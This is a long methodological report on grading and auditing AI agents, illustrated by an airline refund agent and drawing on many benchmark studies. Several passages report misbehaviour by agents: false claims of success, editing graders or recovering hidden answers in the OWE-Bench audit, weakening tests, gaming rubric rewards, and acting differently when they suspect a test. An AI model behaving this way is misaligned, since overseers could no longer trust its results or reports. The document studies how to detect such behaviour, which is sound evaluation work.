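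A direct test is to compare the grader's errors on its own model's runs with its errors on other models' runs. This requires people to label both runs that the grader passed and runs that it failed, which the hand check in Procedure-Aware Evaluation did not do. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a test of whether computer-use agents recover from errors, comes closer. It compared the leniency of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 with human scores on 245 runs by six agents. Overall, Terra's rubric scores were 1.9 points higher than the human scores, but Terra and the human graders passed the same share of runs, 11.8%.

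### When the grader changes

A new version of the grader can change the results even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the airline's supplier updates the model, and the new version is more accurate because it still passes 98% of good runs but only 20% of bad ones. The pass rate on the same October runs would fall from 90% to 87%. If the airline then corrected for errors using the old version's error rates, its corrected figure would fall from 86% to 81%, and it would wrongly report that the agent had got worse.

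The remedy is to run the new grader on the same human-labelled runs, which Fiedler says guidance for practitioners already recommends. The labels describe the runs, so they remain valid when the grader changes. The airline should recalculate the pass rates on good and bad runs for each criterion and each agent it compares, since an improvement on the fee rule could hide a new weakness on tone. If the grader belongs to a panel, the airline should also recalculate the grader's correlation with the other members.

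The grader needs the same test whenever its prompt changes or a new limit is set on how much of the trace it sees. It also needs the test after any training that rewards the agent for the grader's approval, even if the grader hasn't changed, because PROBE's grader became less reliable as the tester learned what it would flag. After such training, people have to label new runs for the test instead of reusing the old ones.

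## How separate checks become a pass or a fail

The refund paid at 14:05 now has several grades. Code confirms that the customer received the right amount, the run fails the approval check, and a grader may find the agent's message clear. The airline has to combine these grades into a verdict on the run, and then combine the verdicts on many runs into a verdict on the agent. People disagree most about whether a violation should cancel an otherwise good result.

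### Weights and gates

One method is to assign points to each criterion and add them up. Suppose the airline sets a pass mark of 75 out of 100.

| Criterion | Points available | Payment at 14:05 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid the right amount, once | 30 | 30 |
| The agent cancelled the booking | 20 | 20 |
| A supervisor approved the refund before the payment | 20 | 0 |
| The agent told the customer about the fee | 10 | 10 |
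| The message meets the quality rubric | 10 | 10 |
| All other bookings are unchanged | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The run passes with 80 points. If the airline makes the approval criterion a gate, meaning that failing it fails the whole run, the same run fails despite its 80 points.

Supporters of weights point out that most faults are small. The gates that removed so many successes in Procedure-Aware Evaluation treat every violation as equally disqualifying, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Partial credit also shows progress, while a gate gives the same zero to an agent that nearly finished and one that never started. *PPT-Eval* (2026) tests agents that edit presentations, and failures on its lesser criteria can lower a score by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

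Grading errors also add up across gates. If a run has to pass 20 gates, and the grader for each one wrongly fails 1% of good work, about 18% of flawless runs will fail. A gate therefore needs a grader that rarely fails good work, which is a reason to use code for the check.

Gates are useful because good results on other checks can't make up for some faults. If an agent spends money without authority, for example, a clear message doesn't make up for it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) calls this danger "averaging away a non negotiable defect". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* keeps safety out of its overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

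The problem gets worse when someone uses the score to improve the system. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small language model trained on medical questions, with a weighted sum of criteria as its reward. Training raised its score on the usual kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by physicians and held back from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A test on the untrained model's answers suggests why, since adding the name of a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

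The researchers then grouped the same criteria, word for word, so that a group counted only if all of its criteria were met, and the model recovered about a third of the loss. It recovered nearly 40% when they treated the whole list as one overall judgement, so gates aren't the only remedy. A language model did the scoring. An airline that only measures its agent doesn't create this pressure, but its engineers could end up with the same trade-off if they keep rewriting the agent's instructions until the score rises.

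It is safer to write gates down separately than to rely on large weights, because a weight that works as a gate can stop doing so when criteria are added. With 100 points in total and a pass mark of 75, a run can lose only 25 points, so it can't pass without the 30 points for the right amount. If the airline later adds criteria worth another 50 points and keeps the pass mark at 75%, a run can lose 37 points and still pass, even if the agent pays the wrong amount.

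### Severity levels

Several recent benchmarks combine gates and weights. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent that programs a machine tool scores zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise it earns points for how closely the part matches the intended shape. *DeliverBench* (2026) weights ordinary criteria from 1 to 10, treats some as deductions, and checks fatal faults separately. Sharma and colleagues use a softer rule in AgentPex, which caps the weighted average at the lowest score on any critical check.

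For the airline, a mixed rule could have three levels of severity.

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent moves money, changes a booking or reveals personal data without the required authority | It pays before the supervisor approves | One fails the run |
| Major | The agent's error could cost the customer money or a choice | It gives the wrong deadline for disputing the fee | Two fail the run |
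| Minor | The error causes only inconvenience | It repeats a paragraph | Lowers the rubric score |

A run passes if it has no critical faults, no more than one major fault and a rubric score of at least 8 out of 10. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar rule that reduces the score to zero if one essential criterion is failed or two are only partly met.

Severity should depend on what the fault could have caused, so the 14:05 payment is critical even though the supervisor approved it a minute later. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines high severity as a potential immediate consequence for patient care. Three radiologists agreed on the severity of the typical error in each scenario before the main runs. With only standard access controls, the six agents committed at least one high-severity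 violation in 7.3 to 27.1% of runs.

Turning severity into a number brings back the averaging problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* assigns low, medium and high severity the values 0.25, 0.5 and 1, multiplies the average severity of violations by their frequency, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of runs then gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one with a low-severity violation in 4%. An operator should also report the number of violations at each severity level.

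### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the airline tests its agent 50 times and finds no early payments. The agent might still pay early in 2% of cases, because an agent with that rate has a 36% chance of making no early payments in 50 runs.

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

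The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The airline needs 299 clean runs to claim a rate under 1%. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives a rate of catastrophic events below 0.1%, the threshold in the last row, as a common rule of thumb for high-risk scenarios. Few operators will run 2,995 realistic tests of one rule, so most should be wary of claiming a rate that low.

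The 1% claim requires 299 runs if there are no violations and 473 if there is one. The airline has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because if it plans 299 and extends the test to 473 only when it finds one violation, an agent with a true violation rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Only runs in which the rule applied count towards n, so a 150-dollar refund adds no evidence about approvals. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every violation. If the grader passes 40% of bad runs, as in the earlier airline example, 299 runs without a reported violation give a weaker bound of about 1.7%.

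The runs must also be independent draws from the work that the claim covers. Suppose the agent always pays early when a customer has two bookings, but never otherwise. If the airline ran a task with one booking 299 times, it would never see this fault, and the runs would support a claim about that task only.

Running several tasks several times each falls somewhere in between. The formula for correlated graders also gives a rough value for correlated runs. With 30 tasks, ten runs of each, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 300 runs are worth about 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 55 independent ones. Eminovic and colleagues had 1,638 runs but treated the 48 basic scenarios as the units of evidence, because runs of the same scenario tend to go right or wrong together. An operator with money for 300 runs learns more about its policy from 300 different cases than from running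 30 cases ten times each.

### Passing the same task every time

Repeated runs show whether an agent can do the same task reliably. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all of k separate runs. If the agent has a 90% chance of passing each run and the runs are independent, pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and pass^8 is about 43%.

Benchmarks average pass^k over tasks, and this average can differ between agents with the same pass rate. An agent that passes each task 90% of the time has a pass^8 of 43%. One that always passes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is easier to manage, because the airline can send the kind of task it fails to a person.

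Real agents fall between these extremes. In the three rounds that Banerjee and colleagues ran of their customer-service benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed an average of 85.5% of tasks per round and passed 78.2% of tasks in all three rounds. If every task had the same 85.5% chance of passing each time, it would have passed about 63% in all three. Many of the failures were therefore on the same tasks.

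To estimate pass^k from n runs of a task, of which c passed, the evaluator calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent passes five runs out of six, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of those leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 33%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied this to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four variants correctly in each of four runs, for a total of 16 correct answers.

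The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed only 86% of families on average. Small differences between models on single answers also became larger on families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 behind on families. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

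Errors compound in the same way for an agent that has to get 16 steps right in a row, but you can't use the exam to predict how often a refund agent will fail. Its questions need no tools, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had already got wrong. Human raters also made mistakes, individually answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

Whether pass^k should decide the verdict depends on the claim. To claim that 99% of October's refunds complied, the airline needs the ordinary pass rate over many different refunds. Pass^k is more useful when one failure makes the whole series a failure, as with a nightly job that has to work every night of the week.

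### Rules that no case triggers

A test suite can produce thousands of clean runs without testing a particular rule, which may be why the scripted conversations in *PROBE* exposed so few violations. In Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark, three of the nine business areas (field service, sales and marketing) have no task that forbids an action. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18 sales tasks in the first round, but none of them tested whether it would take a forbidden action.

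The remedy is a table that maps each policy clause to the cases that trigger it. In the third row below, we assume that the airline has decided to add up all refunds for a booking.

| Policy clause | Test case | Correct conduct | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above 200 dollars | Refund of 255 dollars; the supervisor approves after a delay | Wait, then pay | 140 |
| Approval above 200 dollars | Refund of 255 dollars; the supervisor refuses | Pay nothing and tell the customer | 0 |
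| Approval above 200 dollars | The customer asks for 255 dollars in two payments of 127.50 | Request approval for the total | 20 |
| Disclosure of fees | Refund of 150 dollars after a 45-dollar fee; the customer doesn't ask about fees | State the fee | 139 |

The approval rule applied in only 160 of the suite's 299 runs, so even if every run is clean, the upper bound on that rule's violation rate is about 1.9%. No run tested a refusal. The airline should report that row as untested, because an agent that ignores refusals would get the same result.

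Each test case also has to be fair. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes an automated check that rejects a case if the policy forbids an action in the answer key and there is no workaround. The check accepts a case with a warning if the key merely lists the actions in an awkward order, since the agent can reorder them.

A filled row shows that the suite tested the clause in one situation. Customers will trigger it in others, so the airline should add a test case for each new situation that comes up in a live conversation.

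### Fixing the decision rule before the results

Suppose the airline plans 300 runs and sets a pass mark of 92%. The agent passes 270 runs and fails 18. Another 7 crash, and 5 can't be judged because part of the log is missing.

| Treatment of the 12 remaining runs | Pass rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 270 of 288, or 93.8% | Pass |
| Leave out the crashes and count the undecidable runs as fails | 270 of 293, or 92.2% | Pass |
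| Count them all as fails | 270 of 300, or 90.0% | Fail |

Every row has a respectable argument behind it, so someone who already knows the results can choose the verdict by choosing the row.

Evaluators differ on how to treat cases without a clear verdict. *EIO-Agents* (2026) leaves unresolved verdicts and grader faults out of every denominator. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a system for deciding whether to release software that answers from documents, never lets missing evidence lead to a pass, and instead marks the case "not evaluable" or sends it to a person. Banerjee and colleagues leave out crashes of the test infrastructure but count faults caused by the model, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. They also report the share of tasks that received a valid grade.

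Kelly and colleagues count every refusal, cut-off answer and harness error as a failure. They also publish what would change if all of these counted as correct, so readers who disagree with the rule can see how much it affects the results. Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% of families, but only three pairs of neighbours in the ranking would swap places.

The middle row of the airline's table is the most defensible for a claim about compliance, provided the airline shows that the test equipment caused each crash, then reruns the crashed cases and keeps the original runs. It must show the cause because an agent can also crash a run by repeating a call until time runs out. Undecidable runs should stay in the count, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by leaving poor records.

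The choice of pass mark also needs a reason. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends stricter requirements for agents that act without human review, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. If a clerk checks every refund before it is paid, the airline can accept a lower pass mark than if the agent pays refunds directly.

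Before the first reported run, the airline should therefore write down and date the policy version, the criteria and gates, the severity levels, the pass mark, the number of runs and the treatment of crashed and undecidable runs. Eminovic and colleagues fixed their protocol, scenarios, answer key and analysis code before their main runs in October 2026. They labelled analyses outside the main plan, such as averages across all six agents, as exploratory.

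Changing an answer key after seeing the results is sometimes justified. Suppose the staff discover that the key for the two-payment case wrongly expected the agent to pay without approval. The airline should correct the key so that the result is right, and document the correction so that the result can be audited. The record should include the old and new keys, the reason, the date, who approved the change and which results that person had already seen. The airline should then regrade every run of that case, including the passes, and publish the result under both keys.

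A change to what the agent has to do, such as a new gate, calls for a new version of the test and fresh runs. For example, Banerjee and colleagues' procedure for adding tasks is to give the enlarged set a new version number, rerun the known correct solutions and only then evaluate any agents.

### What a pass does not show

A pass applies only to the agent, tools and conditions tested. The agent's name may refer to a different system a month later. Eminovic and colleagues note that OpenAI offered no dated version of GPT-6.1 Sol, so the company could update the model without changing its name. The airline should repeat the test after any change to the model, instructions, tools or policy, and at regular intervals in case a supplier changes something without notice.

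Changing the simulated customer can also change individual verdicts. Banerjee and colleagues ran six agents on the same tasks with two different language models playing the customer. Average success changed by no more than two points, but between 6.6 and 13.5% of individual verdicts changed, depending on the agent. Much of this was ordinary variation, since 4.9 to 9.6% of verdicts also changed between rounds with the same simulated customer. Real customers differ from both simulators, and the test can't measure that difference.

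*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that many models remain sensitive to rephrased instructions, although most handle tool errors well. A test suite in which every customer writes "I would like to cancel my booking" could miss a fault that appears when someone writes "get me out of this flight".

The agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Developers and government testers have found that recent models often suspect they are being tested. An agent that waits for approval when it suspects a test might not wait when it believes the money is real, and a larger test in the same artificial setting wouldn't reveal the difference. More realistic names, dates and records may make the test harder to recognise but can't rule the problem out.

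The airline can look for such a difference by comparing the test results with those of the order check on live refunds. If 299 test runs contain no early payments and the first 1,000 live refunds above 200 dollars contain 30, the test missed a problem that occurs in live use. The agent may have recognised the test, or real supervisors may take longer to answer than the simulated one did. The airline can investigate the second explanation by repeating the test with longer delays.

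## How failed runs are reviewed

When a run fails, the airline needs to know why before it repairs the agent or reports a score. Anthropic wants failures to "seem fair", so that anyone who reads the trace can see what the agent got wrong. The airline could combine steps from several recent audits into one procedure.

1. The first reviewer reads the task, the policy, the trace and the end state, without the grader's verdict or reason, and writes down which criteria the run met.
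2. The reviewer then learns which criterion the grader failed, still without the reason, and decides whether the fault lies in the agent, the task, the environment, the grader or the policy.
3. For both decisions, the reviewer cites the lines of the trace or log that show it.
4. A second reviewer does the same without seeing the first review.
5. If the two disagree, a third person reads both sets of cited lines and decides.

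Reviewers also need to know which evidence to trust most. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed the failed runs of agents that use websites. They gave the most weight to the state of the website, followed by screenshots, the result of each action, the agent's final answer and, last, the agent's own notes. The notes could help a reviewer find the right step but never outweighed the state of the website. In one setting, the agent wrote in its notes that the task was 100% complete in seven of the 102 failed runs.

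Reviewers who lack evidence are less likely to notice a grader's mistake. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two models review 150 failed runs, then repeated the review without screenshots. The number of correct runs that the models identified as wrongly failed fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

### Sorting failures by cause

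| Cause | Example | What happens to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent pays before the supervisor approves | The fail stands |
| Task | The answer key expects 300 dollars because its author forgot the fee | Correct the key and regrade every run of the task |
| Environment | The test copy of the approval system is offline | Rerun the case and keep the original run |
| Grader | The agent writes "forty-five dollars" but the grader searches for "45" | Change the fail to a pass, fix the grader and regrade |
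| Policy | The policy doesn't say when the agent must mention the fee | Report the result under both readings and ask the policy's owner |

If the records don't show what happened, the reviewer marks the run undecidable.

The safest approach is to rule out the other causes before blaming the agent. Dong and colleagues did this and found the agent at fault in 122 of the 150 runs. The grader had rejected correct work in 16, and a broken task or environment had made success impossible in seven, including a task that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery data. The evidence for the remaining five runs was unclear. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, set aside 431 of 1,674 failed runs for similar reasons, including gaps in the trace.

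An environment fault doesn't always clear the agent. If the approval system is offline and the agent tells the customer that a supervisor has approved the refund, the outage explains the missing approval but not the false statement. The reviewer should record both causes, and the run still fails.

Tasks that every agent fails are worth reviewing early because, according to Anthropic, a 0% pass rate over many attempts usually means the task is broken. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct work. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, but the audit doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks are broken.

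A model can help find such tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool in which a model searches a benchmark for defects and gives each finding a severity and a confidence level. The airline could use these labels to decide what to review first. The confidence level is the model's own estimate, so a person still has to check the evidence.

### Where reviewers disagree

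Two people usually agree on whether a run succeeded. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a second annotator independently graded 30% of the runs by three agents. The two annotators agreed on 89 to 99% of these runs, depending on the agent (kappa 0.77 to 0.88). Dong and colleagues' two groups of human reviewers agreed less often, on 86% of runs (kappa 0.59). The runs they reviewed were harder than average because they included every run on which the two models had disagreed.

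Reviewers find it hard to agree on where a failed run went wrong. *AgentRx* (2026) defines the critical step as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, so a reviewer has to trace a chain of causes to find it. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two annotators looked for the mistake in 30 failed runs and gave the same answer for only 15. One found no mistake in 11 of the runs, and the other found none in seven.

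The airline can therefore base its score on verdicts that two people reached independently, but the step they name is only a starting point for the engineers' investigation. If it can't assign two reviewers to every run, it should assign two to every critical failure, every proposed change of verdict and a random share of the rest.

### Fatigue and deference to the machine

People who see a machine's verdict first tend to follow it, which *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls the rubber-stamp effect. In experiments it cites, people who saw a model's answer before judging for themselves were more likely to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. As people tire of a repetitive task, their checking often turns into passive agreement. The paper is about judging whether documents are relevant to a search, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is for people who read agent traces.

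OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect, and five engineers reviewed each one. To guard against deferring to the automated analysis, the engineers judged each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they read that analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, compared with 200 for the automated pipeline. The largest difference was over tests too weak to catch incomplete work, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the pipeline in 4.1%. The engineers might have missed some of these if they had started from the pipeline's analysis, although OpenAI didn't test that.

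Reviewers who receive only failed runs already know the verdict, even if the grader's reason is hidden. The airline can hide the verdict by mixing in runs that passed, which also exposes reviewers who find fault with everything. The two annotators in *Executable Prefix Values* also read ten decoys. One annotator flagged none of them, and the other flagged one.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests planting wrong labels to test whether reviewers are paying attention. At step 2, the airline could show a false grader verdict on a few runs whose correct verdict it already knows. A reviewer who keeps changing correct judgements to match the grader needs a break or more training. The airline should also shuffle the runs, so that reviewers don't see mostly one version of the agent when they're tired.

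### Why reviewing only failures inflates the score

Suppose the airline grades 1,000 runs and 900 pass. Reviewers read the 100 failures and overturn 20, so the airline raises its reported pass rate from 90% to 92%. But nobody read the 900 passes, and 50 of them were bad runs. The true number of good runs is 900 − 50 + 20 = 870, or 87%. The review increased the overstatement from three points to five, even though the reviewers got every verdict right.

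Reviewing only failed runs can raise the score but not lower it. Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT 5.5's failures in four settings, which raised its success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best setting, completed tasks rose from 51 to 63 out of 165. The corrected scores could still be too high, even if each correction is right, because nobody looked for false passes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own audit.

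This kind of review can also distort a comparison between two agents, because the one that fails more often has more verdicts that reviewers could overturn.

Wrongly failed runs are sometimes a bigger problem than wrongly passed ones. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve had a model check agents' work on 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that the benchmark's tests had rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. An operator can't know which error is more common in its own test until someone also reviews the runs that passed.

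For *TensorBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, two models examined all 1,393 runs for signs of an undeserved pass, such as an empty code change or a weakened test. They found such signs in at most 1.5% of the judged runs for five of the seven agents. The other two agents had pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7%, which the paper treats as looser upper bounds on what those agents completed.

### Sampling the passes

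The remedy is to review a random sample of passes in the same way as the failures. The airline should sample more from the groups of cases where a mistake would be most serious. It has to define these groups before anyone reads the runs, using facts such as the size of the refund.

Suppose 200 of the 900 passes involve a refund above 200 dollars. Reviewers read 100 of these and 100 of the other 700.

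| Group | Passes | Read | Bad runs found | Estimated bad runs in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above 200 dollars | 200 | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| All other runs | 700 | 100 | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 900 | 200 | 18 | 51 |

The corrected pass rate is (900 − 51 + 20) / 1,000, or 86.9%, with a 95% range of roughly 84 to 90%. The groups need separate estimates because the reviewers read half of one and a seventh of the other. If the airline applied the 9% found in the whole sample to all 900 passes, it would estimate 81 bad runs instead of 51. Since people labelled the sample, this estimate doesn't need the earlier correction for a model grader's errors.

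A plain random sample of 200 passes would have included about seven of the 30 bad runs with large refunds, compared with 15 here. After finding 15, the airline should also read the other 100 large refunds.

### The OWE-Bench audit

A model can read every run, and people can then check what it finds. The benchmark *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) used this approach to look for cheating. Fourteen models attempted 26 engineering tasks eight times each, for 2,912 runs in all. Language models read every run for attempts to raise the score without doing the work, such as editing the grader or recovering hidden answers. People then checked each counted finding by hand against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader.

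A finding counted only if the agent had carried out the action and its purpose was clear from the commands. An admission in the agent's reasoning could support a finding but wasn't required, because the amount of visible reasoning varies widely between models. Attempts counted even if the agent later reversed them or a safeguard blocked them.

The audit found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Eight of these had earned some reward, which Cole and colleagues set to zero. This didn't change any model's rank or lower any model's average by more than 0.13 points. They also released the original grades and a list of 11 borderline cases they hadn't counted, with run and step numbers for each.

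A reader who disagrees with Cole and colleagues' judgement can therefore redo the count. Including the borderline cases would raise the total from 38 to 49 runs, or 1.7%. Ten of the 38 were design programs that reused stored example shapes, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind. Excluding those would lower the total to 28, or 1.0%.

The hand check couldn't reveal attempts that the models missed. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did more to test for missed attempts in *Automating ML for Science*. Their auditing agents came from three model families and flagged every known case of cheating from an earlier pilot. Other agents re-audited half of the main runs, and people read a sample of the runs the auditors had cleared. This is good evidence that the auditors could recognise familiar forms of cheating, but new forms might be harder to spot.

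### Telling a false claim from a grading error

If an agent claims success but is scored as failing, either the claim or the score could be wrong. Advani's count of false successes may therefore include runs that were scored incorrectly. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues try to distinguish false claims from scoring errors by rerunning the benchmark's grading code on the agent's saved output.

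| Agent's claim | Recorded result | Result when graded again | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Fail | Fail | The claim was false |
| Success | Fail | Pass | The recorded grade was wrong |
| Success | Pass | Fail | Both were wrong |
| Success | Pass or fail | The code can't run | Unconfirmed |

This review covered five agents on 97 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*. Confirmed false claims ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewing model found no concrete defect behind 29 of Sonnet's 55 claims. Typically, the agent had reported that every check passed when its own numbers fell short.

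Regrading also changed two to nine recorded passes per agent to failures, but only one or two recorded failures to passes. Reviewing only the failures would have missed most of these errors.

The method uses the same grading code both times, so if the answer key is wrong, regrading will repeat the error and make the agent's honest claim look false. Regrading can expose a bad record, but a person still has to check the key. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues checked every confirmed false claim by hand against the trace and found that all of them were false.

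They also tested whether the agent had computed its answer and whether its result stayed the same over five runs. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on *Agents' Last Exam* and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench cleared every check. Some of the rest may still have been valid, because an agent can do a task properly once and fail the next time. On Terminal-Bench, 68 passes failed the check on repeated runs.

### Overrides and appeals

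An override is a reviewer's change to a recorded verdict. Sediqin and colleagues never overwrite the original score, and Gan and colleagues publish the original and corrected scores side by side, with a code for the reason for each correction. An override record for the airline could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and criterion | Run 412, disclosure of the fee |
| Original verdict | Fail, from version 7 of the grader |
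| New verdict | Pass |
| Cause | The grader searched for "45" and missed "forty-five dollars" |
| Evidence | Line 31 of the trace, the agent's message to the customer |
| Reviewers | Two people who reached the same verdict independently |
| Approval | Head of evaluation, 9 November 2026 |
| Effect on other runs | Regraded all 1,000 runs: six fails became passes and two passes became fails |

The last row matters because a fault in the grader usually affects more than one run, and this one can cause false passes as well as false fails.

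The reviewers should propose an override, and someone who neither reviewed the run nor works on the agent should approve it. Only the policy's owner can settle a dispute about what a clause means. The airline could require a second approval before it overturns a critical failure.

The agent's team should be able to contest a finding within a fixed period, say ten working days. The team would have to cite specific evidence, such as a line the reviewers overlooked or a record from another system. An assurance that the agent normally waits for approval wouldn't be enough. Someone who took no part in the first review would then decide the appeal and write down why, and the airline would keep the original finding along with the appeal.

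Appeals can bring back the bias of reviewing only failures, since the agent's team has little reason to contest a pass. So customer-service and compliance staff should be able to contest passes under the same rules. Published audits contain little evidence of how well appeals work, so the airline should track how many succeed and whether they raise or lower the score.

### From a confirmed failure to a permanent test

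Once the reviewers confirm that the agent paid too early, its engineers could change the payment tool to refuse any refund that lacks a required approval. The engineers then have to show that the fix works, which takes more than one clean retest. If the agent used to fail this case 20% of the time, it needs 14 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of passing by luck below 5%.

The retest should also include similar cases that the engineers haven't seen, such as ones with a different amount or a longer delay. In *OWE-Bench*, agents' work scored an average of 18 points higher on cases the agents could use during development than on hidden ones. Likewise, an agent that engineers keep adjusting until it passes one failed case can still fail similar ones.

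The failed case then joins a regression suite, a set of tests that the airline runs after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and expects an agent to pass nearly all of a regression suite. The results shouldn't count towards the airline's compliance rate, because the team chose cases the agent had failed and then repaired the agent to pass them.

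Each test should link to the original finding and the policy version behind it, so the airline can update or retire the test when the policy changes.

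## Who should review, and how independent they must be

The review procedure requires two reviewers, someone to settle their disagreements, and someone to approve overrides. The airline could fill all of these roles with members of the team that built the refund agent, or with people from outside the airline. The choice matters most when a verdict has serious consequences. If the 14:05 payment counts as a critical failure, the airline has to delay the launch, and the people deciding whether it counts may be the same people who would be held responsible for the delay.

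### Four possible reviewers

The agent's builders know it best. They can tell a model mistake from a broken test tool, see every log, and fix a fault on the day they find it. But their fixes can favor their own agent, because they have much less reason to look for faults whose correction would lower its score. The faults that an Anthropic researcher found in CORE-Bench's grader were real, and fixing them helped raise the score of Anthropic's own model.

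A separate unit inside the company keeps much of this knowledge and removes some of the pressure. Banks use such units to check the models behind their lending and risk decisions. US regulators updated their advice on this in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed.

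That standing is weaker than a power to block a release, which the guidance doesn't mention. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use the model before then if it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as closer monitoring. The regulators also say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function.

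Bank supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from this guidance, which excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing fast. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the regulators behind the guidance, announces plans for a request for information on how banks use both. For now, an airline can borrow from the guidance, but if it wants its internal unit to be able to stop a launch, it has to put that power in writing itself. The unit could report to the finance director instead of the head of the agent project, and only the chief executive could overrule it, in writing. If the airline had to launch before the review was finished, it could limit the agent to refunds that don't need a supervisor's approval.

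Another advantage of an outside firm is that nobody's promotion there depends on the launch. It has seen other companies' agents fail, and customers or insurers can read its report without having to trust the airline. But the airline picks the firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that most third-party audits of algorithms work this way today.

The last option is for someone other than the airline, such as a regulator or an insurer, to appoint and pay the reviewer. This reviewer has no business to lose by reporting a failure, but it knows the agent least well. It also needs an enforceable right to see the records, because the airline has no commercial reason to cooperate. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, such reviewers barely exist for AI agents.

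### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly auditor's report. The experiment covered the part of this system in which plants chose and paid private audit firms. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 such plants to a different system.

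| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Fee | The plant negotiates it and pays about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees with accuracy |

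Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both sets of reports with independent measurements.

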